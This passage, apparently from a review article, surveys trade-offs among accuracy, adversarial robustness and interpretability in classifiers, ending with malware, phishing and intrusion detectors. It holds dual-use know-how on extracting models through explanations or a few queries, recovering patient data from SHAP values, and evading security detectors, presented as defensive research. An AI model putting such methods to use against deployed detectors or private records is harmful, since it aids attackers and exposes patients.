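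*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) also found this pattern among ordinary models. It tested 18 of them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the more accurate ones could be fooled by smaller changes to the images. On one of its fitted curves, going from 70% to 80% accuracy roughly halves the change an attacker needs. The models also differed in design, so accuracy may not be the cause. In the phishing comparison described earlier, XGBoost was more accurate than logistic regression but no easier to evade by the median measure.

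### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors a model makes under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Training for accuracy reduces a model's natural error, the share of cases it gets wrong before any attack. It does not account for boundary error, the share of cases the model gets right but that an attacker can push across the decision boundary, where the prediction changes. Robust error is the sum of the two. If a malware detector misclassifies 2% of files without an attack and an attacker can push another 30% across the boundary, its robust error is 32%.

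The two parts can conflict completely. Zhang and colleagues imagine one feature that runs from 0 to 1 in bands of width ε, with the correct label alternating from band to band. The most accurate classifier follows every band and has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every case is within ε of a neighbouring band. A classifier that always answers "positive" has no boundary, and its natural and robust errors are both 50%. This useless classifier therefore scores better on robust error, much as the rule that never raises a sepsis alert scores better on accuracy.

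In this example, moving a case into the next band changes its correct label, so a good classifier should change its answer. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, calls a change relevant if it alters the true class and irrelevant if it does not. Adding unused bytes to a malicious program is irrelevant because the program is still malicious. A real rise in a patient's temperature can be relevant, and a sepsis model that ignored it would give a stable but wrong answer. The usual definition of robust accuracy keeps the original label after every change, so it makes sense only when the permitted changes are irrelevant.

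Zhang and colleagues turned the split into a training method called TRADES, which minimises the average of

φ(f(x)·y) + max φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ)

Here f(x) is a score whose sign gives the prediction, and φ is a penalty that grows as its argument becomes more negative. The first term penalises wrong answers. The second penalises disagreement between the prediction at x and the prediction at the worst input x′ within ε of x. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. In the example with bands, a very large λ leads to the accurate classifier, and a very small λ leads to the classifier that always answers "positive".

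### Richer models and the attacker's reply

Papernot and colleagues reject the idea that accuracy and robustness are opposites, because nobody could fool a classifier that was right on every possible input. Training does not produce such a classifier because it minimises average error on the expected data. Mistakes on rare inputs hardly affect that average, and an attacker can choose those inputs.

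Their formal argument starts with a limited class of models, such as all linear classifiers. Let L be the lowest expected loss in that class on ordinary data. An attacker is present with probability q and presents data on which even the best model in the class, chosen with that attack in mind, has a loss of L + α. Then no model in the class can have an expected loss below

L + qα

If a model's error rate is L without an attacker and at least L + α with one, and an attacker is present a fraction q of the time, the overall error rate is at least the weighted average (1 − q)L + q(L + α). For example, if L is 5%, α is 20 percentage points and q is 10%, the overall error rate is at least 7%.

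A second theorem applies to a richer class of models that lowers the smallest achievable loss by at least β on any data. Some model in that class has an expected loss below L + qα − β. If β is three percentage points, the error rate in the example drops below 4%. In that case, more complexity improves both accuracy and resilience.

The theorem assumes an attack designed for the simpler class. If an attacker finds an equally effective attack on the richer class, the first bound applies again. Papernot and colleagues also assume plenty of training data, since a complex model trained on too little will overfit, learning chance patterns in the training set. They do not derive α, so a hospital or a security team cannot use the theorems to predict how large the damage will be.

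Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, also attributed the trade-off to models that are too simple, using a problem on which no linear classifier can be both accurate and robust. A richer class of models can help with such problems, but not with the Tsipras dataset, where the bound applies to every classifier.

### When one model can be both accurate and robust

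The strongest reply to Tsipras and colleagues is that real classes may not overlap as theirs do. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call classes r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. Suppose a classifier assigns every input to the class of the nearest example. If an attacker moves an example by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. The classifier therefore labels every example correctly, with or without the attack.

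They measured the separation in four image collections. Distance here means the largest difference in any single pixel value between two images, on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures exclude a handful of duplicated or very noisy pictures.

| Image collection | Usual attack budget ε | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
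| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

In every case the distance is more than twice the budget, so a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for these pictures. The Tsipras data do not meet this condition because normal distributions have no outer limit and the two classes overlap.

The existence of such a classifier is weaker evidence than it may seem. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, and two pictures count as far apart if they differ clearly in just one of them. The nearest-member rule also requires knowing every picture that could belong to a class, but Yang and colleagues could measure only the pictures in the collections. Their theorem shows that a good classifier is possible on these benchmarks, but it gives no practical way to train one.

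In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (October 2026) prove a theorem that allows the classes to overlap. They compare the best possible robust classifier with the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest error achievable with full knowledge of the distribution, and place no limit on the complexity of either. If the attacker's budget is ε, the gap between the two decision boundaries is at most a constant times √ε when the Bayes boundary has corners, and a constant times ε when it is smooth. Cutting the budget to a quarter therefore halves the first bound and quarters the second.

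"Accuracy" in this theorem means the distance between boundaries, not the error rate. The classifiers disagree only on cases that fall between their boundaries, so a small gap has little effect on the error rate if few cases lie there. In the Tsipras example, a typical case is only about 0.03 from the averaging classifier's boundary, so a small movement affects nearly every case. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes smoothly varying features, because the example's strong feature takes only two values. The theorem's constants also typically grow with the number of features.

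The theorem also requires a lot of data. The number of examples grows as (1/ε)ᵏ, where ε is the budget and k is at least 1.5 times the number of features. For ten features and a budget of 0.1, that is at least 10¹⁵ examples, ignoring constant factors. The proof needs this many for its guarantee, but a real problem may need far fewer.

### What causes the loss in practice

When classes overlap, some loss is unavoidable. When they are well separated, the loss must come from limited data, an unsuitable type of model or the training method. Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that it comes mostly from the difficulty of learning a robust rule that also works on new cases.

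On CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained network had 93.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under attack. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy to 83.5% and raised robust accuracy to 43.5%. Under attack, the adversarially trained network classified about 93% of its training images correctly, so it was complex enough to fit those images robustly, but it did much worse on new ones. On the easier MNIST digits, TRADES reached 99.6% clean and 98.7% robust accuracy, with clean accuracy no lower than under ordinary training.

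Adding dropout to TRADES recovered some of the lost accuracy. Dropout, a common technique for preventing overfitting, switches off random parts of the network during training. On the house-number images, it raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. The clean-accuracy gap between TRADES and an ordinary network shrank from 4.0 points when neither used dropout to 2.6 points when both did. On CIFAR-10 the improvement was smaller, and a gap of about 7.4 points remained.

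*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) also lists additional unlabelled examples among the methods that improve the available combinations of clean and robust accuracy. But more data may not eliminate the loss of clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training on MNIST gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary training when they had few training images, but lower clean accuracy as they added more. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, in its simplified setting, a fixed loss of clean accuracy generally remains even with unlimited data.

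Robustness also depends on which examples a model is trained on. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a simple model in which the useful signal in some "hard" examples is smaller than the change an attacker can make to the input. Training on more of these examples raises clean accuracy on hard cases but lowers robust accuracy, because an attacker can reverse the signal the model learns from them.

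A developer can narrow down the cause by measuring robust accuracy on both the training and test data. If it is high on the training data but low on the test data, as on CIFAR-10, more data or better protection against overfitting may help. If it is low on both, the model may be too simple, the training may have failed, or the attacker may be able to make examples from different classes indistinguishable. In the last case, no model will do much better without features that are harder to manipulate.

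### How much clean accuracy robust models lose

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy without showing how an ordinary model would have performed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary models. The table gives averages, with losses in percentage points of clean accuracy.

| Images and attack budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Loss against matched architecture | Loss against best standard model |
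|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 across the whole image | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 per pixel value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The comparison with a matched architecture gives the better estimate of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best standard model may be more accurate due to a larger network or pretraining on an enormous collection of other images. About half of the matches use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average losses range from 4.0 to 14.0 points. Only two robust models beat their matched baselines, each by about 0.4 points.

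Some choices in the comparison make the gap in clean accuracy between standard and robust models look smaller than it is. About a quarter of the robust models on the two 8/255 tracks had extra training data, and the ImageNet baselines come from an older training recipe that has since been improved. On the other hand, the gap may have narrowed since the newest model was released in 2024, because robust models had been catching up. On ImageNet, their average clean accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, while the best standard model went from 87.5% to 91.0%.

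Whether the added robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks occur, which is q in Papernot and colleagues' theorem. If an ordinary CIFAR-10 model fails on every attacked image, as Yang and colleagues' did, the average robust model in the first row makes fewer errors overall only when attackers manipulate more than about 12% of the images. That calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which a bank or a hospital would not.

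### Why image results transfer only partly

In an image benchmark, the attacker may change every pixel a little. In files and web addresses, some features cannot change without breaking the program, while an attacker can change others enormously with almost no effort, for instance by adding harmless content. A limit such as ε = 8/255 has no natural equivalent there, and Tsipras and colleagues say that the right set of permitted changes depends on the field. Attackers also have one-sided aims. A malware author wants malicious files to pass as harmless and has little reason to make harmless files look malicious, so Papernot and colleagues describe models of the attacker's effort that cover changes to malicious cases only.

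Tables also have far fewer features than photographs. In the Tsipras construction, η would have to be about 0.43 to reach 99.87% accuracy with 48 weak features, the number in the phishing data. The attacker would then have to shift each feature by 0.87 standard deviations, compared with 0.06 when there are 10,000. Tiny accumulated changes are therefore less likely to explain failures on small tables, although tree ensembles can fail at smaller shifts for other reasons.

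The separation argument also transfers poorly to patient records. Two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, so the distance between the classes is zero and Yang and colleagues' theorem does not apply. Small differences may also be informative. A model trained to give the same answer at 37.8°C and 38.2°C would resist small manipulations of the temperature, but it would also miss some of the information in a fever. Radiology is closer to the benchmarks because its inputs are images, and researchers have trained radiology models adversarially.

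For most hospital models, changes in patients or procedures are a more common danger than deliberate attacks. VanillaBench measures robustness only against deliberate attacks, so a high score does not show that a model will stay accurate when a hospital introduces a new laboratory test.

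## Whether an understandable model is harder or easier to attack

Researchers have studied how interpretability relates to robustness less than they have studied how much each reduces accuracy. Some results suggest that understandable models are harder to attack, and others suggest that they are easier. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "understandable", which can mean that outsiders can inspect the model, that explanations of its predictions make sense to a person, or that the model is simple. A model can have one of these properties without the others, and each affects attacks differently.

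### What an attacker gains from seeing the model

If an email service publishes the weights of a logistic regression that detects phishing, attackers can see which features count most against an email and change the ones that are easiest to alter. A published decision tree even shows them the exact value at which the answer changes. But the service's staff can read the model too, and they can remove a feature that is easy to manipulate before anyone exploits it.

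Keeping an understandable model secret gives little protection. A logistic regression on the 48 features in the phishing data has 49 unknown numbers, one weight per feature and a constant. Each exact probability the service returns gives one linear equation for them, so 49 well-chosen queries reveal the whole model. A service that returns only "block" or "allow" reveals less with each answer, but an attacker can still find the cut-off on a single feature by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. Ten queries narrow that range to about a thousandth of its original width.

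### Copying a model through its explanations

Black boxes usually take more queries to copy than understandable models, but explanations can reduce the number. A copy lets attackers test changes without the owner noticing. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) examines services that return a gradient, which gives the effect on the score of a small change in each feature. For a linear score, the gradient is the list of weights, so one explanation reveals all of them. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies, reports that a copy of a small image-recognition network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient explanations, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels.

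A counterfactual explanation shows a similar case with a different outcome, such as the same loan application with a slightly higher income. This gives an attacker a point just across the model's decision boundary. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, used 1,000 queries for such explanations to build a copy that agreed with the original model on about 93% of cases in a census dataset.

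SHAP rankings seem to help attackers much less. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a published copying attack, which changes the features an explanation ranks highest, with a version that changes randomly chosen features. Across 30 combinations of dataset and model type, copies made with SHAP rankings agreed with the original model 0.16 percentage points less often on average than copies made with random choices, a difference well within chance.

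LIME, a method that fits a simple model around one case, helped attackers only because it reports numerical features as ranges, such as an age between 37 and 48. Using the ends of these ranges to choose queries raised agreement by up to 41 points. By default, the ends are quartiles of the service's background data, and attackers who computed quartiles from their own data did about equally well. The service's ranges gave a clear advantage, of 5.4 points, only when the attackers had examples from fewer than half of the classes.

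Magara and colleagues then built an attack that requests no explanations. On datasets with numerical features, its copies agreed with the original model about seven percentage points more often than those of the published attack, which had access to both the rankings and the ranges. A service therefore cannot prevent copying just by turning explanations off. The new attack still needed the service to return probabilities and the attacker to know the model type, and it did worse than the published attack on purely categorical data.

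These tests covered only the order of the SHAP values, but the sizes of the values can reveal more. For a linear score, the version of SHAP that varies features independently gives feature i the value wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight and mᵢ its average. An attacker can work out the weight from two queries with different values of the feature. Someone who knows the weights and averages can also calculate another patient's data from that patient's SHAP report. Oksuz and colleagues describe a study that recovered such data exactly for linear regression. A hospital therefore has to protect explanations as carefully as the patient records used to produce them.

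### Whether it helps to hide a defence

An attacker who cannot query a model can still prepare an attack on a substitute trained on similar data. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine such attacks across 181 image models, 18 of which served as substitutes. Some models were ordinary and others were "defended", meaning they were built to resist manipulated images. The study tested whether a defender loses anything by revealing which kind it uses. The table gives error rates under one of the stronger attacks.

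| Attacker's substitute | CIFAR-10, ordinary target | CIFAR-10, defended target | ImageNet, ordinary target | ImageNet, defended target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 15.7% | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 29.8% | 29.5% | 34.8% | 36.4% |

Attackers did better when the substitute model matched the target, so they have a reason to find out which model the defender chose. Fenaux and colleagues measured the value of that knowledge with two games. In the secret version, a Nash game, each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. In the open version, a Stackelberg game, the defender chooses first and the attacker sees the choice.

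On CIFAR-10, a defended model makes fewer errors whichever substitute the attacker uses, so the defender should always use a defended model and can announce this without raising the error rate. On ImageNet, an ordinary model does slightly better against a defended substitute, because it is more accurate to begin with. The best secret strategy there is to pick the ordinary model at random 21.5% of the time, which holds the error rate to 36.1%. A defender who has to announce one model should choose the defended one. The attacker then uses a defended substitute too, and the error rate is 36.4%.

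Openness raised the error rate in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points. When attackers could also choose among the nine attacks, openness raised the error rate by 0.18 points on ImageNet and did not change it on CIFAR-10. The design could not have shown a benefit from openness, because the open defender had to commit to a single model. A standard theorem about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss implies that a defender who announced the odds of using each model but kept each draw secret would do as well as a fully secret one. The small increase in error therefore comes from giving up the random choice, not from disclosure itself. Fenaux and colleagues still treat the increase as a warning, since the attacker learned only whether a defence existed.

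Hiding the weights did little for ordinary models in the same tests. The strongest attack caused errors on 98% of CIFAR-10 images without any access to the target. Defended models made errors on at most 29%, compared with about 47% for the robust leaderboard models discussed earlier, which attackers could access directly. The two groups overlap but are not identical. Still, the gap suggests that hiding the weights does add some protection to models that are already robust.

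### Why robust networks tend to give clearer explanations

Robustness can also improve explanations. A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by how strongly a small change in it would affect the model's output or its loss, the penalty for a wrong answer. For an ordinary network, these maps often look like noise. Adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst permitted change, which for a small budget ε per pixel is roughly

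L(x) + ε Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

Here L(x) is the loss on the original image, and ∂L/∂xᵢ is its sensitivity to pixel i. The second term penalises sensitivity to every pixel, so the trained network stays sensitive mainly to pixels that improve its predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) tested whether doctors find the resulting maps useful. Six radiologists rated maps for 100 images of each type on a scale from 0 (useless) to 5 (points unambiguously to the disease).

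| Type of image | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with dual batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

Batch normalisation rescales the values that pass between a network's layers. In the dual version, the network uses one set of scaling numbers for ordinary images and another for manipulated ones, and the same weights for everything else. Han and colleagues trained a dual network on 191,027 chest X-rays and found no significant difference between its AUC and that of an ordinary network. Adversarial training with a single set of scaling numbers had clearly lowered AUC on the smaller MRI and CT collections. On 22,433 X-rays from a different source, the dual network performed almost as well as the ordinary one but was slightly worse for some conditions, such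 as an enlarged heart.

The best average rating was still only about halfway up the scale. The method also seems to be accurate with one set of scaling numbers and resistant to attack with the other. That is a problem for a hospital, which cannot tell in advance which images someone has manipulated.

Radiologists may like a map because it resembles anatomy, whether or not the network relied on the highlighted areas. Sadria, Layton and Bader (2023), in *Adversarial training improves model interpretability in single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, avoided this problem by simulating gene activity in which they already knew the key genes. The simulation had 2,700 cells of nine types and 65 key genes. Adversarial training raised a network's accuracy under attack from as low as 30% to almost 100%. The researchers also recovered more of the key genes for most cell types when they applied six explanation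 methods to the adversarially trained network.

Later studies of images mostly agree. In *Secure Diagnostics* (Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues, 2025), orthopaedic surgeons marked the decisive points on 69 X-rays of fractures. The 5% of pixels that a saliency map rated highest contained 10% of these points for a standard network and 17% to 33% for five robust ones. The standard network was also an older design and less accurate, so robustness may not explain the whole difference.

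Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, asked 65 graduate students how much each saliency map made them trust the model's classification. With adversarial training, their average rating rose from 2.02 to 3.08 out of 5, although clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.9% to 80.5%. The maps also changed less when the researchers added random noise to an image, but they changed more relative to the change in the model's output. Adversarial training may explain part of that relative increase simply by making the output change less, which raises the ratio even if the maps are just as stable.

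A clear saliency map can still be easy to falsify. An attacker can alter an image so that the prediction stays the same but the saliency map resembles that of another image. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with networks trained by TRADES. As robust accuracy rose from 0% to 35%, the difference between the map and the attacker's target nearly doubled, both before and after the attack. The attack removed 40% of that difference for the ordinary network and 38% for the most robust one, so the relative protection hardly improved. Using a different training method, Chen and colleagues made explanations easier to manipulate without changing robust accuracy.

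Results from images may not carry over to other data. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that people may not recognise the features that resist attack, and that adversarial training can then make explanations less faithful to the model. The gene-expression study is evidence that this is not a general rule, but a phishing detector would need to be tested separately.

### How far an attacker can move a linear score

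A model can be interpretable without being robust, as *Towards White Box Deep Learning* (2024) also concludes. The advantage of some simple models is that their owners can calculate exactly how robust they are. A linear model computes the score

s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Suppose an attacker who wants a lower score can change each feature by up to ε. The best attack lowers every feature with a positive weight by ε and raises every feature with a negative weight by ε. The score then falls by

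ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

and no other change within the budget can lower it further.

If a logistic regression has weights of 2, −1.5, 1 and 0.5, their absolute values add up to 5. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.3 can therefore move the score by at most 1.5. A phishing page with a score of 1.2 has a predicted probability of 77%. The attacker can lower its score to −0.3, or 43%, and get past a detector that blocks pages above 50%. A page with a score of 2 cannot fall below 0.5, or 62%, so the detector still blocks it. If the attacker can change only the last two features, the score can move by at most 0.45.

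The owner can therefore find the exact robust accuracy by counting the correctly classified test cases whose scores are further from the cut-off than this limit. If one attack on a neural network fails, a better one might still succeed.

The limit matters only relative to the size of the scores. The averaging classifier of Tsipras and colleagues was also linear, with weights that added up to only 1, but its scores were so close to zero that tiny changes to the inputs reversed nearly all of them.

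A GAM without pairwise terms allows a similar calculation. For each feature, the owner finds the largest drop in the curve within ε of the case's value, and adds up the drops. The total is small when the curves are gentle, but jagged curves, like those the EBM produced for the *Titanic* data, can let a tiny change have a large effect.

### When a small tree can be both accurate and robust

In a decision tree, a small change in the first feature can send a case to the other half of the tree, where the questions may be completely different. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri, 2021) investigates which properties of the data allow a small model to avoid this problem.

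They started with r-separation, the condition under which an accurate and robust classifier exists. If r-separated data have d features scaled from −1 to 1, some tree classifies all the training data correctly with a depth of at most 6d/r. With ten features and an r of 0.1, that tree could have up to 600 levels, far too many to read. Some separated data require enormous trees. For example, if the label depends on whether an odd number of 48 yes-or-no features is present (the earlier table showed this with three features), a tree needs nearly three trillion nodes to reach even 51% accuracy.

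A stronger condition makes small models possible. Suppose some linear score, with absolute weights that add up to 1, is at least γ for every positive case and at most −γ for every negative one. An attacker with a budget of ε can move this score by at most ε, so the linear rule withstands any budget below γ. Moshkovitz and colleagues proved that, for any weighting of the cases, a threshold on a single feature then classifies at least about 1/2 + γ/2 of them correctly. An algorithm can therefore build an accurate model by adding one threshold at a time and reweighting the cases after each step.

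The result is a risk score, similar to a doctor's checklist. Each condition that holds adds a point, and the prediction is positive if at least half of the conditions hold. A risk score is equivalent to a decision tree that tests the same condition at every node on a given level, so changing one feature alters some points but does not change which conditions are tested.

The method makes the score robust in the following way:

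- It reverses features where necessary, so that every condition has the form "this feature is at least θ". Raising a feature can then never lower the score.
- Before training, it lowers every feature of each positive case by τ and raises every feature of each negative case by τ. These are the most damaging changes that an attacker with a budget of τ could make.
- If the score classifies one of these shifted cases correctly, it also classifies every other version of that case within the budget correctly.

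With τ set to γ/2, the shifted data still satisfy the condition with a margin of γ/2, so the algorithm can learn an accurate score from them.

Real data satisfy the condition only loosely. To make the classes linearly separable in 13 datasets, Moshkovitz and colleagues removed between 0% and 35% of the cases from each, and the remaining margin, γ, was often tiny. For a dataset of spam emails, γ was 0.000002 on features scaled from 0 to 1, so the guarantee covers no realistic attack there.

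They also tested the method where the guarantee did not apply. The risk score was the smallest model on nine datasets and the most robust on eleven, although six of those eleven were ties. The table compares it with an ordinary tree and with a robust tree, which is trained to allow for an attacker moving cases across each threshold. The last column gives the average size of the smallest change that alters a correct prediction.

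| Dataset | Model | Splits or conditions | Accuracy | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Ordinary tree | 20.3 | 76% | 0.23 |
| Heart disease | Robust tree | 13.6 | 79% | 0.31 |
| Heart disease | Risk score | 9.5 | 82% | 0.32 |
| Spam email | Ordinary tree | 153.9 | 92% | 0.00 |
| Spam email | Robust tree | 72.3 | 87% | 0.04 |
| Spam email | Risk score | 5.6 | 79% | 0.05 |
| Diabetes | Ordinary tree | 31.2 | 74% | 0.08 |
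| Diabetes | Robust tree | 27.9 | 73% | 0.08 |
| Diabetes | Risk score | 2.1 | 65% | 0.15 |

On the heart data, the risk score was the smallest, most accurate and most robust of the three models. On the spam data, increasing τ from 0 to 0.25 made the score both simpler and more robust, cutting it from 22.5 conditions to 2.3 and raising the change needed from 0.006 to 0.33. But the version in the table was 13 points less accurate than the ordinary tree, and the robust tree withstood almost as large a change while losing much less accuracy. On the diabetes data, the risk score was no more accurate than labelling every patient positive, which is correct for 65% of cases.

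## The three properties in malware, phishing and intrusion detectors

Most of the robustness tests so far let an attacker change every feature a little, which suits photographs better than files and web addresses. Someone who writes malware or phishing pages can also see which attempts fail and try again.

### How security differs from other prediction problems

Malware authors often test early versions of their work against detectors by submitting them to public scanning services, according to *Trident* (2026), a study of malware detection with language models. A detector's training data therefore come partly from attackers who were trying to beat older detectors. *Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* (Spring, Fallon and colleagues, 2019), a Carnegie Mellon University guide for buyers, warns that an adversary's behaviour last month may not predict next month's.

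Attacks are also rare, so small error rates produce many false alarms. In an example from the guide, a company receives 1,000 outside emails a week, 50 of them malicious. A detector that misjudges 1.9% of each class, which was XGBoost's overall error rate on the phishing data, would catch 49 of the 50 and wrongly flag 18 of the others. The share of alerts that are false can be much higher for network traffic. If one connection in 10,000 belongs to an attack, a detector that classifies 99.9% of each class correctly raises ten false alarms for every true one. On a network with ten million connections a day, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms daily.

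The data also change quickly. Security researchers usually call this distribution shift over time "concept drift". In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on Android apps from 2013 and tested them on later ones. The table gives F1 scores in percent for detectors that use features read from an app's files without running it. LightGBM is a gradient-boosting program similar to XGBoost. The other two rows show methods that update the detector with up to 400 newly labelled apps a month.

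| Detector | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, trained once | 91.6 | 40.3 | 35.7 |
| Updated, method of Chen, Ding and Wagner | 95.9 | 87.0 | 70.5 |
| Updated, CADE | 92.4 | 52.2 | 20.6 |

LightGBM's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.84, a much smaller drop than in its F1 score. The model still ranked most malicious apps above harmless ones, so an outdated threshold or a different share of malware probably explains part of the drop in F1. Attackers caused only part of the drift. Harmless apps changed more than malicious ones, especially in how their functions call each other, probably because Android and its programming tools changed.

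Updating a detector requires correct labels, which experts need time to produce. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) points out that the most common drift alarms track a model's error rate. These alarms are of limited use for malware because true labels arrive late. New features also keep appearing. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) studied Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024 and found that 85% of the distinct features in their 30-month test period had never occurred in the training year.

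### An altered file must still work

A detector converts a file into a list of features, but nobody can reliably convert a chosen list of features back into a working program. Researchers therefore distinguish the feature space, where the model calculates, from the problem space, where the attacker edits actual files. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) set out four conditions for a realistic attack:

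- The attacker has the means to make the change.
- The altered program keeps its malicious behaviour.
- It looks plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The change survives preprocessing, such as a step that strips out unused code.

Code that an attacker inserts to change one feature usually changes others too (*How to Train your Antivirus*, 2024).

A detector's measured resilience depends heavily on whether attacks must produce real files that are still malicious. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), an attack could change the feature lists of PDF files without restriction, and neural networks classified only 0.62% of the results correctly. The researchers then turned 495 of the 3,416 evasive lists back into real PDFs. Accuracy rose to 35% on the features of those files, and to 94% when the files also had to be malicious, because most of the seemingly successful attacks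 had destroyed the malware. *Phantomware* (2026) adds that for some combinations of malware and detector, no working evasive version exists.

In the problem space, attackers can also make some changes that a perturbation budget would rule out, because a victim never looks at a program's bytes. A phishing page, however, has to fool a person as well as a detector, so Apruzzese, Conti and Wang tested people's reactions to altered phishing pages in two studies with 470 participants. A test that allows small changes to every feature can make a detector look weaker or stronger than it would be against a real attacker.

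### Five attacks on three kinds of detector

Rajhans and Khawarev's July 2026 study uses such a test but is unusually useful because it measures accuracy, robustness and the stability of explanations on the same models. Besides the phishing addresses, it covers three sets of network traffic. It uses one part of UNSW-NB15, with 82,332 records and 43 features. It also draws 40,000 records with 10 features from NF-ToN-IoT, which covers internet-connected devices, and 20,000 with 83 features from HIKARI-2021, which covers encrypted web traffic.

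They trained a random forest and an XGBoost model on each dataset, and a small neural network on the phishing data and UNSW-NB15. They used five attacks, the first two only on the neural network and the others only on the tree ensembles:

- FGSM moves every feature by the full budget in the direction that increases the network's loss.
- PGD takes ten smaller steps and recalculates the direction each time.
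- ZOO estimates the direction by changing one feature at a time and measuring the effect on the loss.
- Square Attack makes up to 150 queries with random changes and keeps those that increase the loss.
- HopSkipJump uses only the predicted label. It finds the decision boundary by repeated halving and then searches along it.

The Robustness Index (RI) is a model's average accuracy over all budgets up to a maximum:

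RI = (1/ε_max) ∫ Acc(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε_max

Acc(ε) is the accuracy under attack with budget ε, and ε_max is 0.3 standard deviations per feature. In practice, the researchers measured accuracy at ten evenly spaced budgets, including zero. Because RI averages these accuracies, models that fail in different ways can get the same score. A model whose accuracy falls steadily from 98% to zero has an RI of 0.49. So does a model that stays at 98% up to half the maximum budget and then drops to zero, even though small changes don't reduce its accuracy.

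The table shows the results for the tree ensembles. ESI, in the last column, measures the stability of SHAP explanations under ZOO.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | RI, ZOO | RI, Square | RI, HopSkipJump | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.287 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 | 0.111 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806* | 0.184 | 0.844 | 0.142 |
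| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 | 0.068 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 | 0.214 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 | 0.159 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 | 0.140 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 | 0.056 |

*The study also gives this value as 0.949.

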